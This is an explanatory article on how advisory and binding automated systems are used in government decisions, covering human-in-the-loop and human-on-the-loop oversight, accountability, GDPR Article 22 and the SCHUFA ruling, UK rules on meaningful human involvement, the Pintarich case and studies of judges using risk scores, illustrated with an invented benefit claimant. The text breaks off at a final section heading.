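# Advisory and binding AI in government decisions, and who answers for them

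## What separates advising, deciding and supervising?

Public bodies use computer systems to settle large numbers of cases, such as who receives a benefit, how much tax a household owes or which visa applications need a closer look. In some offices an official may ignore the system's output, while in others the output becomes the decision as soon as it appears. Other arrangements fall between these, with someone approving, watching or correcting the output. The software may follow rules that programmers wrote by hand or use machine learning, which derives patterns from past cases. Some newer systems are AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps without instructions for each one. Any of these technologies can fill any of the roles below.

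Three questions are enough to describe an arrangement:

- Who holds the legal power to decide the case?
- Does the result take effect before a person acts on it?
- May a person change it?

Advisory and binding systems differ in whether a person has the legal power and the freedom to change the result. An *advisory system* gives its output to an official who has the legal power to decide otherwise. The output of a *binding system* determines the decision, and no one has the power to change it before it takes effect.

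Another pair of terms describes when a person acts. In a *human-in-the-loop* design, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on that case. In a *human-on-the-loop* design, decisions take effect by default while a person monitors them and can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. A simple test is to ask what would happen if the person went on holiday and nobody covered for them. Cases would pile up in the first design, but decisions would still take effect in the second.

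The two distinctions cut across each other:

| | Nothing takes effect until a person acts (in the loop) | The result takes effect by default (on the loop, if someone is watching) |
|---|---|---|
| A person may change the result first | A caseworker weighs advice, or an officer approves or rejects a draft | A supervisor can veto a result during a waiting period |
| No person may change the result first (binding) | An assessor enters the facts and must issue whatever the system calculates | The result goes out at once, and a supervisor, if there is one, can only correct it afterwards |

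People tend to overlook the assessor in the bottom left. No decision could be issued without the assessor's work, so there is a human in the loop, but the assessor has no say in the outcome. Assessors of older people in Australia have had to work with a tool of this kind. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) writes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that it is a mistake to assume that human supervision stops a decision from being automated, or that the human operator always has the authority to override. Its example of missing authority is the algorithm that Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used to set school grades in 2020. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

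On the right-hand side of the table, the differences depend on whether the supervisor can step in before or after the office releases a result. Baum and Laux argue that the amount of time elapsed does not matter. A weekly check of unreleased results can still protect the person concerned from an error, whereas a weekly audit of letters already sent mostly helps to improve later letters.

The labels also apply to individual decisions, so one piece of software may need several. Baum and Laux describe a car that waits for the driver's confirmation before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to object. A benefit office might require an officer to approve every refusal while its software sets the amount of every award on its own.

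### One claim under four arrangements

Joan Pike, an invented claimant, earns 600 a month cleaning a school. She claims help with her rent, which is open to people who earn less than 1,100 a month. The school's payroll failed in January and February, so she received three months' wages in March. The benefit office's software takes income from the latest month of payroll data, which gives 1,800, so it outputs a refusal even though Pike is entitled to the money.

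If the software only advises, a caseworker opens the claim and sees a note that Pike's income appears to be over the limit. The caseworker holds the legal power, reads the claim and writes the decision. The file then contains the caseworker's reasons and, if the office keeps it, the original recommendation, so a later reader can compare the two. The caseworker could catch the mistake before it does any harm, because Pike has sent in her payslips and two of the last three months are blank. But if the caseworker just copies the 1,800 across, the error looks like a human finding in the file. Baum and Laux point out that two people in the same position can differ in whether they form a judgement independently or through the machine. A caseworker who reads the payslips before the note is a better check than one who reads them afterwards or not at all, even though the formal arrangement is the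 same.

When an officer must approve each case, the software also drafts the refusal, which waits in a queue until the officer approves or rejects it. Little has to change legally, because the officer still holds the power and nothing happens to Pike until the officer acts. But agreeing with the draft takes one click, while disagreeing means opening the claim, finding the payslips and *overriding* the output, that is, replacing it with a different decision in this one case. The record consists of the draft, a name and a time, so unless the office also logs how long the officer had the file open, a four-second approval looks the same as a forty-minute one. The officer can still notice the mistake before the refusal takes effect, but only by checking the evidence behind the draft. If the officer lacks the authority, information, skill or time to change the result, the approval is only *nominal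 review*.

Under supervision, no one has to approve each result. The software issues its decisions at midnight, and during the afternoon a supervisor watches the pending results on a screen and can stop any of them. Pike can lose her claim without anyone acting on it. The log records the payroll figure, the result and the time, but it records the supervisor's involvement only when he or she stops a claim. Pike's entry would therefore look the same whether the supervisor checked her claim and agreed with the result or never saw it. Baum and Laux maintain that watching without intervening still has value, since an attentive supervisor would have stopped a defective result. That seems right, but the log does not show whether anyone was attentive. The first chance to catch the error is that afternoon, when a supervisor with 900 results on the screen is more likely to notice that refusals have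 doubled than that one school paid a cleaner late. After midnight, the error will come to light only through an audit or a complaint.

The agency may also give nobody the power to step in. When the payroll figure arrives, the refusal takes effect without any official acting on the claim, so the first person who could notice a problem is Pike, when she opens the letter. The people whose choices settled the claim made them months earlier, when they wrote the rule that the latest month counts and connected the software to the payroll data. The record can still be excellent. With fixed rules, an auditor who has the inputs and the right version of the software can repeat the calculation exactly. The result will be 1,800 again, because the software correctly applied a rule that was bad for people with late wages.

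She may still be able to appeal. A result is binding if nobody can change it before it takes effect, but a tribunal may overturn it later. How much an appeal helps her depends on *contestability*, the practical ability of an affected person to learn of, challenge and correct a decision. If the letter gives no income figure, she has to guess what went wrong. If the school had paid her on time, though, either automatic arrangement would have given her the money overnight, while an approval queue might have taken weeks.

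### Where the terms come from

The idea that automation comes in degrees owes much to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report that reviewed how people control remote machines that search the sea floor and recover objects. Nobody could then build a machine to do such work unaided, and the report offered a scale of levels between full human control and full computer control. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and its inventors never meant it to guide designers.

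In the version of the scale that Baum and Laux quote, the computer at level 5 "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it allows the person "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". For Pike, this is the move from the approval queue, where a claim nobody looks at is delayed, to the midnight run, where it is refused. Baum and Laux complain that the scale treats this change as a small increase in machine authority.

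Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects for a different reason. A single line from human control to automation implies that more of one means less of the other, whereas Shneiderman treats them as two dimensions, so a design can be high on both. In the benefit office, software that fetched Pike's payslips, added them up and flagged the two blank months would automate more of the job than software that only displayed 1,800, and would also give the caseworker more control over the result. Shneiderman also reports that Sheridan was surprised by how seriously readers had taken the levels.

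The loop terms became prominent through military planning. The US Air Force predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of decisions. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, later sorted robotic weapons into three groups. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only with a human command. On-the-loop weapons act under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons need no human input. The report counts an on-the-loop weapon as effectively out of the loop if supervision is very limited. It held that no out-of-the-loop weapon existed yet, and it classed the guns that already shot down incoming rockets as merely automatic. Supervision of those guns was still open to doubt, because by one account quoted in the report, the operator of an American model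 has half a second to override it.

Usage varied even then. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared its terms with those of a US Defense Department directive and found that the directive also used "autonomous weapon system" for weapons under human supervision.

Civilian policy adopted the vocabulary within a few years. In April 2019 the European Commission, in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), named three ways to secure oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and "human-in-command", roughly the power to decide whether and when to use a system at all. The Commission added a condition missing from the military definitions, that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs, other things being equal. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission used its own phrase, "human-over-the-loop", for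 the supervisory role in its *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020). *Singapore's AI Governance Framework* (2019), a summary of the first edition, describes the person in that role as having the option to adjust the system's parameters. For someone in Pike's position, that option could be quite different from a veto over her own case.

Authors still use the terms inconsistently. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), uses "in the loop" in its strict sense, where a person validates or corrects a suggestion before anything happens. An essay in the legal forum Verfassungsblog (2025) applies the phrase to any process in which human involvement is important but is not the whole process, which would cover most of Pike's four arrangements. Datacraft's *Human oversight*, a guide for AI developers, extends "on the loop" to include human intervention during a system's design.

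*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for some of the confusion. It traces "human in the loop" to three traditions that give the human different jobs. In aviation the human prevents accidents, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises force, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback or labels that a system learns from. With AI agents, all three jobs can fall to a single user who also has their own work to do. We therefore learn little from an agency's assurance that it keeps a human in the loop unless we also know whether cases wait for that person and whether that person may change them.

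### Accountability, responsibility and liability

If Pike wants to know why she lost her rent support, somebody has to explain it to her or to a body acting on her complaint. This is usually called accountability, a word often used merely to praise good government. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or a whole organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

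In Pike's appeal the agency is the actor and the tribunal is the forum. The agency explains that it used the March payroll figure. The tribunal asks why the agency ignored two blank months, finds that it was wrong to do so, and orders it to decide again. If the agency had only published its income rule on a website, that would have been transparency, which Bovens regards as a very important precondition of accountability but not as enough, because no particular forum has to examine what an agency publishes. Consulting claimants before the launch would not count as accountability either, because accountability in this sense concerns past conduct.

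Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include consequences. Some think reporting, debate and judgement are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, distinguishes a real obligation to answer from supplying information without commitment. He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress for people even though they cannot punish anyone. Accident researchers worry about punishment in particular, because staff who expect it stop reporting errors. EU aviation law therefore protects employees who report safety problems, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. Bovens's view is compatible with this concern as long as the consequence can be an order to the agency to reopen every claim with late wages, rather than a penalty for the caseworker.

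Software cannot be the actor in an accountability relationship. It can produce an explanation that a tribunal may find useful, but a person or an organisation has to justify relying on the software and bear the consequences.

Moral responsibility and legal liability are different, though the terms are easily confused. Bovens points out that languages including French, German, Dutch and Japanese have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not distinguish it from "responsibility". Someone is *morally responsible* if they deserve blame or praise, which usually requires that they knew, or should have known, what was happening and had some control over it. When nobody meets those conditions for a harm, philosophers say there is a *responsibility gap*. Someone is *legally liable* if the law makes them pay compensation or suffer a penalty, which does not always require blame. Employers,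 for example, commonly have to pay for their employees' negligence.

In Pike's case, blame, the duty to explain and the duty to compensate can easily arise separately. A caseworker who saw the blank months and refused the claim anyway, because it was nearly five o'clock, is to blame, but if Pike never complains, no forum may ever ask about it. The head of the agency may have to explain the refusal to a parliamentary committee without having heard of Pike. And if the law provides compensation for late payment regardless of fault, the agency will owe Pike compensation even if everyone who worked on the income rule took reasonable care.

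## When does the law treat a recommendation as the decision?

In much of Europe, data protection law places extra duties on a benefit office if software alone refuses a claim. Most of those duties fall away if a caseworker refuses it after consulting the software, so what the claimant can demand from the office depends partly on what the caseworker did. Courts and regulators therefore have to decide how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being automated, and they look beyond who held the legal power to make it.

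### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, and it applies to public bodies as well as companies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that is better known as SCHUFA, sets out three conditions, all of which must hold:

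- There is a "decision".
- The decision is "based solely on automated processing, including profiling".
- It has legal effects for the person or "similarly significantly affects" them.

The regulation does not define "decision". The Court reads the word broadly, relying on a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law) under which a decision "may include a measure". A decision therefore does not have to be a formal ruling.

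The recital's examples of "solely automated" decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. But Article 22 covers automated processing in general, so a fixed income rule like the one in Pike's case can fall under it as easily as machine learning.

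A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or duties, such as the refusal of a benefit. The words "similarly significantly" extend the article to outcomes like a refused loan, which can harm a person just as much even though nobody has a right to a loan.

The refusal of Pike's claim in the midnight run meets all three conditions if nobody looked at the claim, even if a supervisor was watching the totals on a screen. If a caseworker reads her payslips and then decides, the article does not apply. The approval queue is harder to classify because a person acts on every claim but may have no influence on the result.

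Although the article is worded as a right, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. An organisation may automate a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person gives explicit consent. A benefit office has no contract with Pike, and her consent would hardly be free when she needs the money for rent. Public bodies will therefore usually need a law that authorises the automation.

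Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that an authorising law must also provide these rights, along with measures to reduce and correct errors. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must also tell people that it uses automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". When an official makes the decision, these special rules do not apply, but the GDPR's general rules still do, including the duty to keep data accurate.

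### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that supplies banks with scores estimating how likely people are to repay their debts. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has. A woman known in the case as OQ applied for a loan, and the lender turned her down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she believed were wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

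The score was formally advisory, since a bank could lend to anyone it liked. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020, and OQ went to court. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU said that the score could itself count as a decision. The judges considered the term "decision" broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affected OQ significantly, even though a bank decided whether to lend to her.

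Under this reasoning, the score is itself a decision, made before the bank's refusal. If the refusal were the only decision, a court would have to examine whether the bank's staff had played a real part in it. Instead, the court can apply the words "solely automated" to the calculation of the score, in which the bank's staff had no part.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as the decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score. The bank might have to explain the score to OQ but generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges also saw a risk that companies could circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work in this way.

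A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. The same score sent to a lender who gave it little weight would not be a decision. The judgment gives no percentage, and the phrases it uses for a lender's reliance on the score are not equivalent. A lender who refuses 70% of applicants with low scores may "draw strongly" on them but does not refuse in "almost all cases". The finding also covered only low scores, so an output can apparently count as a decision if it reliably leads to refusals, even if a good score does not reliably lead to a loan.

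### What this means for public bodies that use scores

The same reasoning applies to public bodies and to decisions that aren't about credit. Suppose Pike's benefit office buys a score from a contractor that estimates how likely each claimant is to have misreported income, and caseworkers refuse nearly everyone who scores above 80. The score is probably an automated decision in its own right. Whoever is legally answerable for producing it needs one of the three exceptions, which for a benefit will usually mean legislation. A law that only allows the office to use scores may not be enough. The Wiesbaden court had this doubt about the German statute on credit scoring, which regulates the use of a score but not its production.

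The explanation is owed to Pike by the "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever determines why and how personal data is processed. SCHUFA and the lender were separate controllers. If a contractor only runs software on the office's instructions, the office would normally be the sole controller and have all the controller's duties. Either way, the office would be wise to obtain the factors and weights when it signs the contract, because it may be unable to get them once a claimant asks for an explanation.

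The answer is less certain if the office calculates the scores itself. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved, and its concern about missing information hardly applies when one agency both calculates the score and issues the refusal, since that agency holds everything Pike might ask for. The office could argue that the caseworker's refusal is the only decision. But the Court's main test was whether the score played "a determining role", and an internal score can do that too. If a tax authority produces the scores and a benefit office acts on them, the situation is again very close to SCHUFA.

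The legal status of an office's system can also change after the office buys it, because it depends on how staff use the system. If caseworkers look into 1,000 claims with bad scores and refuse 600, the score is one consideration among several, but if they refuse 980, it looks much more like SCHUFA's. Refusals could rise from 600 to 980 over a couple of years without any change to the software, because the workload grew and caseworkers stopped disagreeing with the scores. To notice this, the office would have to record how often they depart from the score. Even then the figure is hard to interpret, since conscientious caseworkers would also refuse 980 claims if 980 of the scores were right. The CJEU did not ask whether the banks had good reasons for following SCHUFA's scores.

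Many public bodies use scores only to choose which cases to investigate. If investigators clear most of the people the system flags, a flag has little effect on who keeps a benefit. But if the office suspends payments as soon as the system flags someone, the suspension is probably a significant automated decision, whatever the investigators later conclude.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package it presented as simplifying the EU's digital laws. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, criticises how the proposal reframes the contract exception, arguing that if a company may judge what is necessary by how it has designed its own service, automation becomes lawful just because the business model depends on it. Domínguez de Olazábal works for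 European Digital Rights (EDRi), which campaigns against much of the package. Even if this reading is right, the change to the contract exception would help a lender much more than a benefit office, which has no contract with its claimants.

Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council, were reluctant to reopen Article 22. The Council's first compromise text appeared to drop both the proposed changes to the article's structure and the Commission's new definition of personal data, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June note, reports five compromise texts since January and describes a version that would amend fourteen articles of the GDPR.

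The Council approved its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* focuses on a new legal basis for using personal data in AI, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* covers cookies, research and the reporting of security incidents. Neither article mentions Article 22, so neither confirms that the October text still leaves it unchanged. The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position, and once it does, it must agree on a final text with the Council. Until then, the current Article 22 applies, as the CJEU interpreted it in SCHUFA.

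### The British test of meaningful human involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since changed its own version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, sets out the new definition. A decision is solely automated if there is no *meaningful human involvement* in it. The statute now makes clear that a person's mere presence does not count as meaningful involvement.

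Parliament also relaxed the rules for solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, quotes the ICO describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British benefit office could let software refuse Pike's claim without relying on an exception, although it would still need an ordinary legal basis for using her data. It would have to tell her about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, so a disability benefit that relies on medical records would be harder to automate than help with rent.

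The *Data Protection Act 2018* now contains a parallel test for police forces and other law enforcement bodies, limited to decisions with adverse effects. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, but the Act sets no threshold. It also lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying kinds of cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A minister could use this power to decide that quick approvals do not count, or that they count regardless of what the reviewer does.

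According to Inside Privacy's summary, the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 says the person's involvement must be active rather than tokenistic. Its open-ended list of criteria says that reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing or building the system does not count as involvement, since that work comes before any real decision and cannot directly influence a specific outcome. The ICO's position seems right because the officials who chose the latest-month rule in Pike's case could not have known about her two blank months, even though they had more effect on her refusal than anyone else.

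The draft also excludes systems that merely apply rules a human has already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. Taken literally, this might exclude Pike's refusal, because the software only applied an income rule that officials had written. The ICO probably does not intend this. Its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the impact assessment for the same draft, lists welfare eligibility checks among the public sector's uses of automated decision-making. The guidance would be more useful to benefit offices if it explained how checking a claimant's income differs from checking the type of a payment card.

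The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the text on the ICO's website was still a draft in June. The ICO plans to use the guidance when it prepares a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### A letter that was not a decision

OQ wanted the court to recognise an automated output as a decision because that would give her rights against the company that produced it. Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, wanted a court to do the same for a computer-generated letter because it was in his favour.

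In November 2014 Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. An officer in Hobart, Ian Celantano, discussed the debt with both men by telephone and then keyed some information into a template for bulk letters. The system produced and sent a letter that Celantano had not read. In the letter, dated 8 December, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of about $839,000 by the end of January, "inclusive of" an estimated amount of interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter had gone out in error and that he still owed interest. In 2016 the office waived a small part of the interest, and Pintarich went to court, arguing that the letter had already waived nearly all of it.

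Pintarich lost by two judges to one in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle both the tax and the interest. But they held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had concluded only that Pintarich could have until January to pay. He had reached no conclusion about waiving the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. Since nobody else had considered the request either, there was no decision, and the tax office was free to make one later.

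The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair and that people might feel less able to rely on letters from government agencies. They thought the situation was unusual and unlikely to arise often.

Justice Kerr, who dissented, doubted this because government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He argued that the legal idea of a decision has to change as the way agencies make decisions changes. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. In his view, the case was no different from one in which an official dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. Kerr also pointed out that the bank may have lent money it would otherwise have refused.

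Kerr's test seems better suited to people who have only a letter to rely on. Pintarich could not check what Celantano had been thinking. The majority replied that an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect a conclusion, but in this case much of that evidence was Celantano's own account of his thinking.

The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018). The Tax Institute's commentary found the debate over what counts as a decision of no practical help in running a modern tax system. The case leaves open whether someone in Pintarich's position has a remedy. He also tried to argue that the letter had created a contract, or that he was protected by estoppel, which can stop a party from going back on a statement others have relied on. The court would not consider either argument because he had not raised them at the trial.

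If courts applied the majority's reasoning to every system, a fully automatic one could never make a decision, because no person reaches a conclusion in the individual case. Legislatures can avoid this by providing that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision, and Kerr cited an Australian law on business names that does so. The majority also accepted that its general description of a decision might not suit every legal issue, so it is unclear from the judgment how courts would treat an automated refusal like Pike's. Her refusal letter could be a decision under a data protection law like the GDPR, because of its effect on her, but not under the law that gives the agency its powers.

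### Can an agency escape by adding a reviewer?

A rule that applies only to solely automated decisions gives agencies a reason to add a person but have them do as little as possible. An officer who spends four seconds approving each refusal gets through 900 in an hour. If this counted as human involvement, the office would avoid the prohibition in the EU and the special safeguards in Britain. Pike could then be worse off than under full automation, because she would receive the same wrong refusal but lose the specific right to have a person look at it.

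Some evidence suggests that organisations misdescribe their systems, whatever their motives. The ICO's impact assessment reports that many classify their systems as "decision support" because automated decision-making, by definition, involves no meaningful human role. The assessment infers that many systems keep some human involvement, and cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs.

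A recruitment study that the ICO published alongside the draft guidance gives reason to doubt such descriptions. The regulator worked with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Inside Privacy reports that many of them called their tools decision-support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that the tools were often making the decisions without meaningful human involvement. The employers had volunteered, and the study covered hiring rather than welfare, so it does not show how common the problem is in government. Nor does it show that any employer added a reviewer to escape the law. They may have believed that a person at the end of the process was enough.

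Defenders of the threshold can reply that a nominal reviewer makes no legal difference. In Britain, human involvement must be meaningful, and the officer with four seconds per case would surely fail the ICO's test. In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling goes further in one respect, because even a reviewer who reads every file may make no legal difference if a bad score still almost always leads to a refusal.

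This is a good legal answer, but someone still has to find out what the reviewer did. Pike receives a letter with an officer's name on it, and to claim the special rights she would have to show that the officer's review was only a formality. The evidence for that is in the office's logs. The GDPR helps somewhat, because it requires controllers to demonstrate that they comply with its basic principles. A regulator could reasonably expect an office that relies on human involvement to produce records of the time spent on each case, the documents the officer opened and how often officers disagreed with the recommendation. Without such records, the office would struggle to show that its reviews were meaningful. But a regulator has to request the records, and it cannot do that for every system.

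Lawmakers can also reduce the incentive to evade the rules on automated decisions. A British office that admits its decisions are fully automated generally has to offer safeguards, whereas an office in the EU may have to stop until its parliament passes a law allowing it to continue. The British office therefore has less to gain from adding a token reviewer, but Pike loses the protection of a ban.

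An agency could also offer an explanation and a new review by a person to everyone who receives a significant decision, however the decision was made. The ICO's draft similarly encourages an organisation to apply the safeguards to everyone if it cannot reliably tell which people a decision will affect significantly. An agency that is unsure whether its reviewers do enough could take the same approach. This would add reviews, but only for the people who ask for one.

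Where courts follow *Pintarich*, an agency also takes a risk when its officers approve refusals without considering them. If a valid decision requires someone to have reached a conclusion, a claimant could argue that an officer who clicked through 900 refusals in an hour, spending four seconds on each, never reached a conclusion about her claim. The argument might well fail, because that officer at least intended to refuse each claim, while Celantano never considered the interest. But to defend the refusal, the agency would have to explain what the officer thought about in that time.

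## How do officials use advice they are free to reject?

The officer who approves 900 refusals in an hour is hypothetical, but researchers have measured how real officials treat automated advice, mostly by studying judges in the United States. Those judges often disagree with their software. This does not show that letting officials reject advice protects anyone, because they can use advice badly in several ways.

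Joan Pike's caseworker might see the note that her income is over the limit and refuse the claim, even though her payslips and the two blank months are in the file. This would be *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Another caseworker might check most notes but accept this one because he already believes that cleaners hide cash earnings. Researchers call this *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a view one already holds. Other caseworkers have stopped reading the notes. They might well approve Pike's rent support, but they might also approve claims from people whose notes correctly said they were ineligible.

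An office needs to know which of these problems it has, because a remedy for one can make another worse. A warning that the software makes mistakes could prompt a trusting caseworker to open the payslips. The same warning would give a prejudiced caseworker an excuse to reject whichever notes he dislikes, and it would not help with a caseworker who never reads the notes.

### Bail judges with and without a score

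After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home until the trial and whether they must first pay cash bail, a deposit held by the court. Dozens of jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or face a new arrest. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may reject.

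It is hard to tell whether such a recommendation helps. A judge who agrees with it may have been persuaded by it, or may have thought the case was obvious. If the judge orders cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved without bail, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by showing judges the recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. Any systematic difference between decisions made with and without the recommendation must then come from the advice.

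*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial covering 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges saw a tool's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Their decisions matched the recommendation in about 75% of cases when they saw it and in 70% when they did not. Most of the agreement was therefore not deference to the tool, since seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The change was larger when the tool recommended cash bail, which judges ordered in 52% of those cases if they saw the recommendation and in 43% if they did not.

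The advice did not make the judges significantly more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if a judge ordered cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or released someone who then missed court or committed an offence. The share of wrong decisions was about the same with and without the advice. The data were interim, but the estimates were fairly precise. The researchers also estimated that if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations, more people would have faced unnecessary cash bail, particularly non-white defendants. So it was probably good that the judges in Dane County often rejected the advice, though seeing it did not make them noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

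A larger trial in Utah had a similar effect on agreement from a very different starting point. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first arrests in four counties. The judge there decides alone, without a hearing, from a computer file containing the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal records the judge looks up and, in randomly chosen cases, the PSA. The judges were much harsher than the tool. They released about 20% of the people it recommended for release without cash bail if they had not seen the recommendation, and 28% if they had. Overall agreement rose from about 42% to 48%.

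The scores work the same way everywhere, but each area has its own formula for turning them into recommendations, which may partly explain why the tool was harsher than the judges in Wisconsin and more lenient than the judges in Utah. Either way, the advice moved about six decisions in a hundred towards the tool's recommendation. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, concludes that the tools have so far had at most modest effects and finds no sign that judges rely on them too much.

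This conclusion may not apply to a benefit office. Judges are used to making up their own minds, and nobody can easily discipline them for disagreeing with a computer. A caseworker with a daily target and a manager who reads the statistics is in a weaker position to disagree. The trials show that officials can resist advice, but not that they generally will.

### Judges who disagreed with the goal

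Before the trials, some researchers expected large gains from risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation in which replacing judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's cut crime by up to 24.7%. But such simulations assume that the algorithm decides, whereas a real tool only advises, and the judge may have a different goal.

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, but judges kept the final say. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people who scored just below the cut-off for a lenient recommendation with those just above it. The two groups were much alike apart from the recommendation, so differences in their sentences show its influence. Those just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail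 or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

The judges therefore paid attention to the scores. But fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for an alternative to jail or prison received one, and the judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The state locked up as many nonviolent offenders as before, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

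The researchers attribute much of this to how judges treated young people. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young defendants had high scores. Yet courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because people tend to blame the young less for what they do. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In the researchers' simulation, it would have risen by 15 points if the judges had always followed the scores.

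A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may fully understand the score, so more training in statistics would not change the decision. The judge and the tool's designers disagree about whether a sentence should reflect only the risk of another crime. The legislature could settle this by changing the guidelines, or by openly telling judges to give less weight to youth. Both choices have drawbacks. In the 2024 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

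Kentucky's judges also returned to their old habits. In 2011 the state made a risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined more than a million criminal cases and found that judges changed how they set bail, but that the number of people released rose only slightly, and even this effect wore off. Missed court dates and offences before trial also increased, which counts against the hope that the scores would let judges release more people at no risk to the public.

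### Advice as cover

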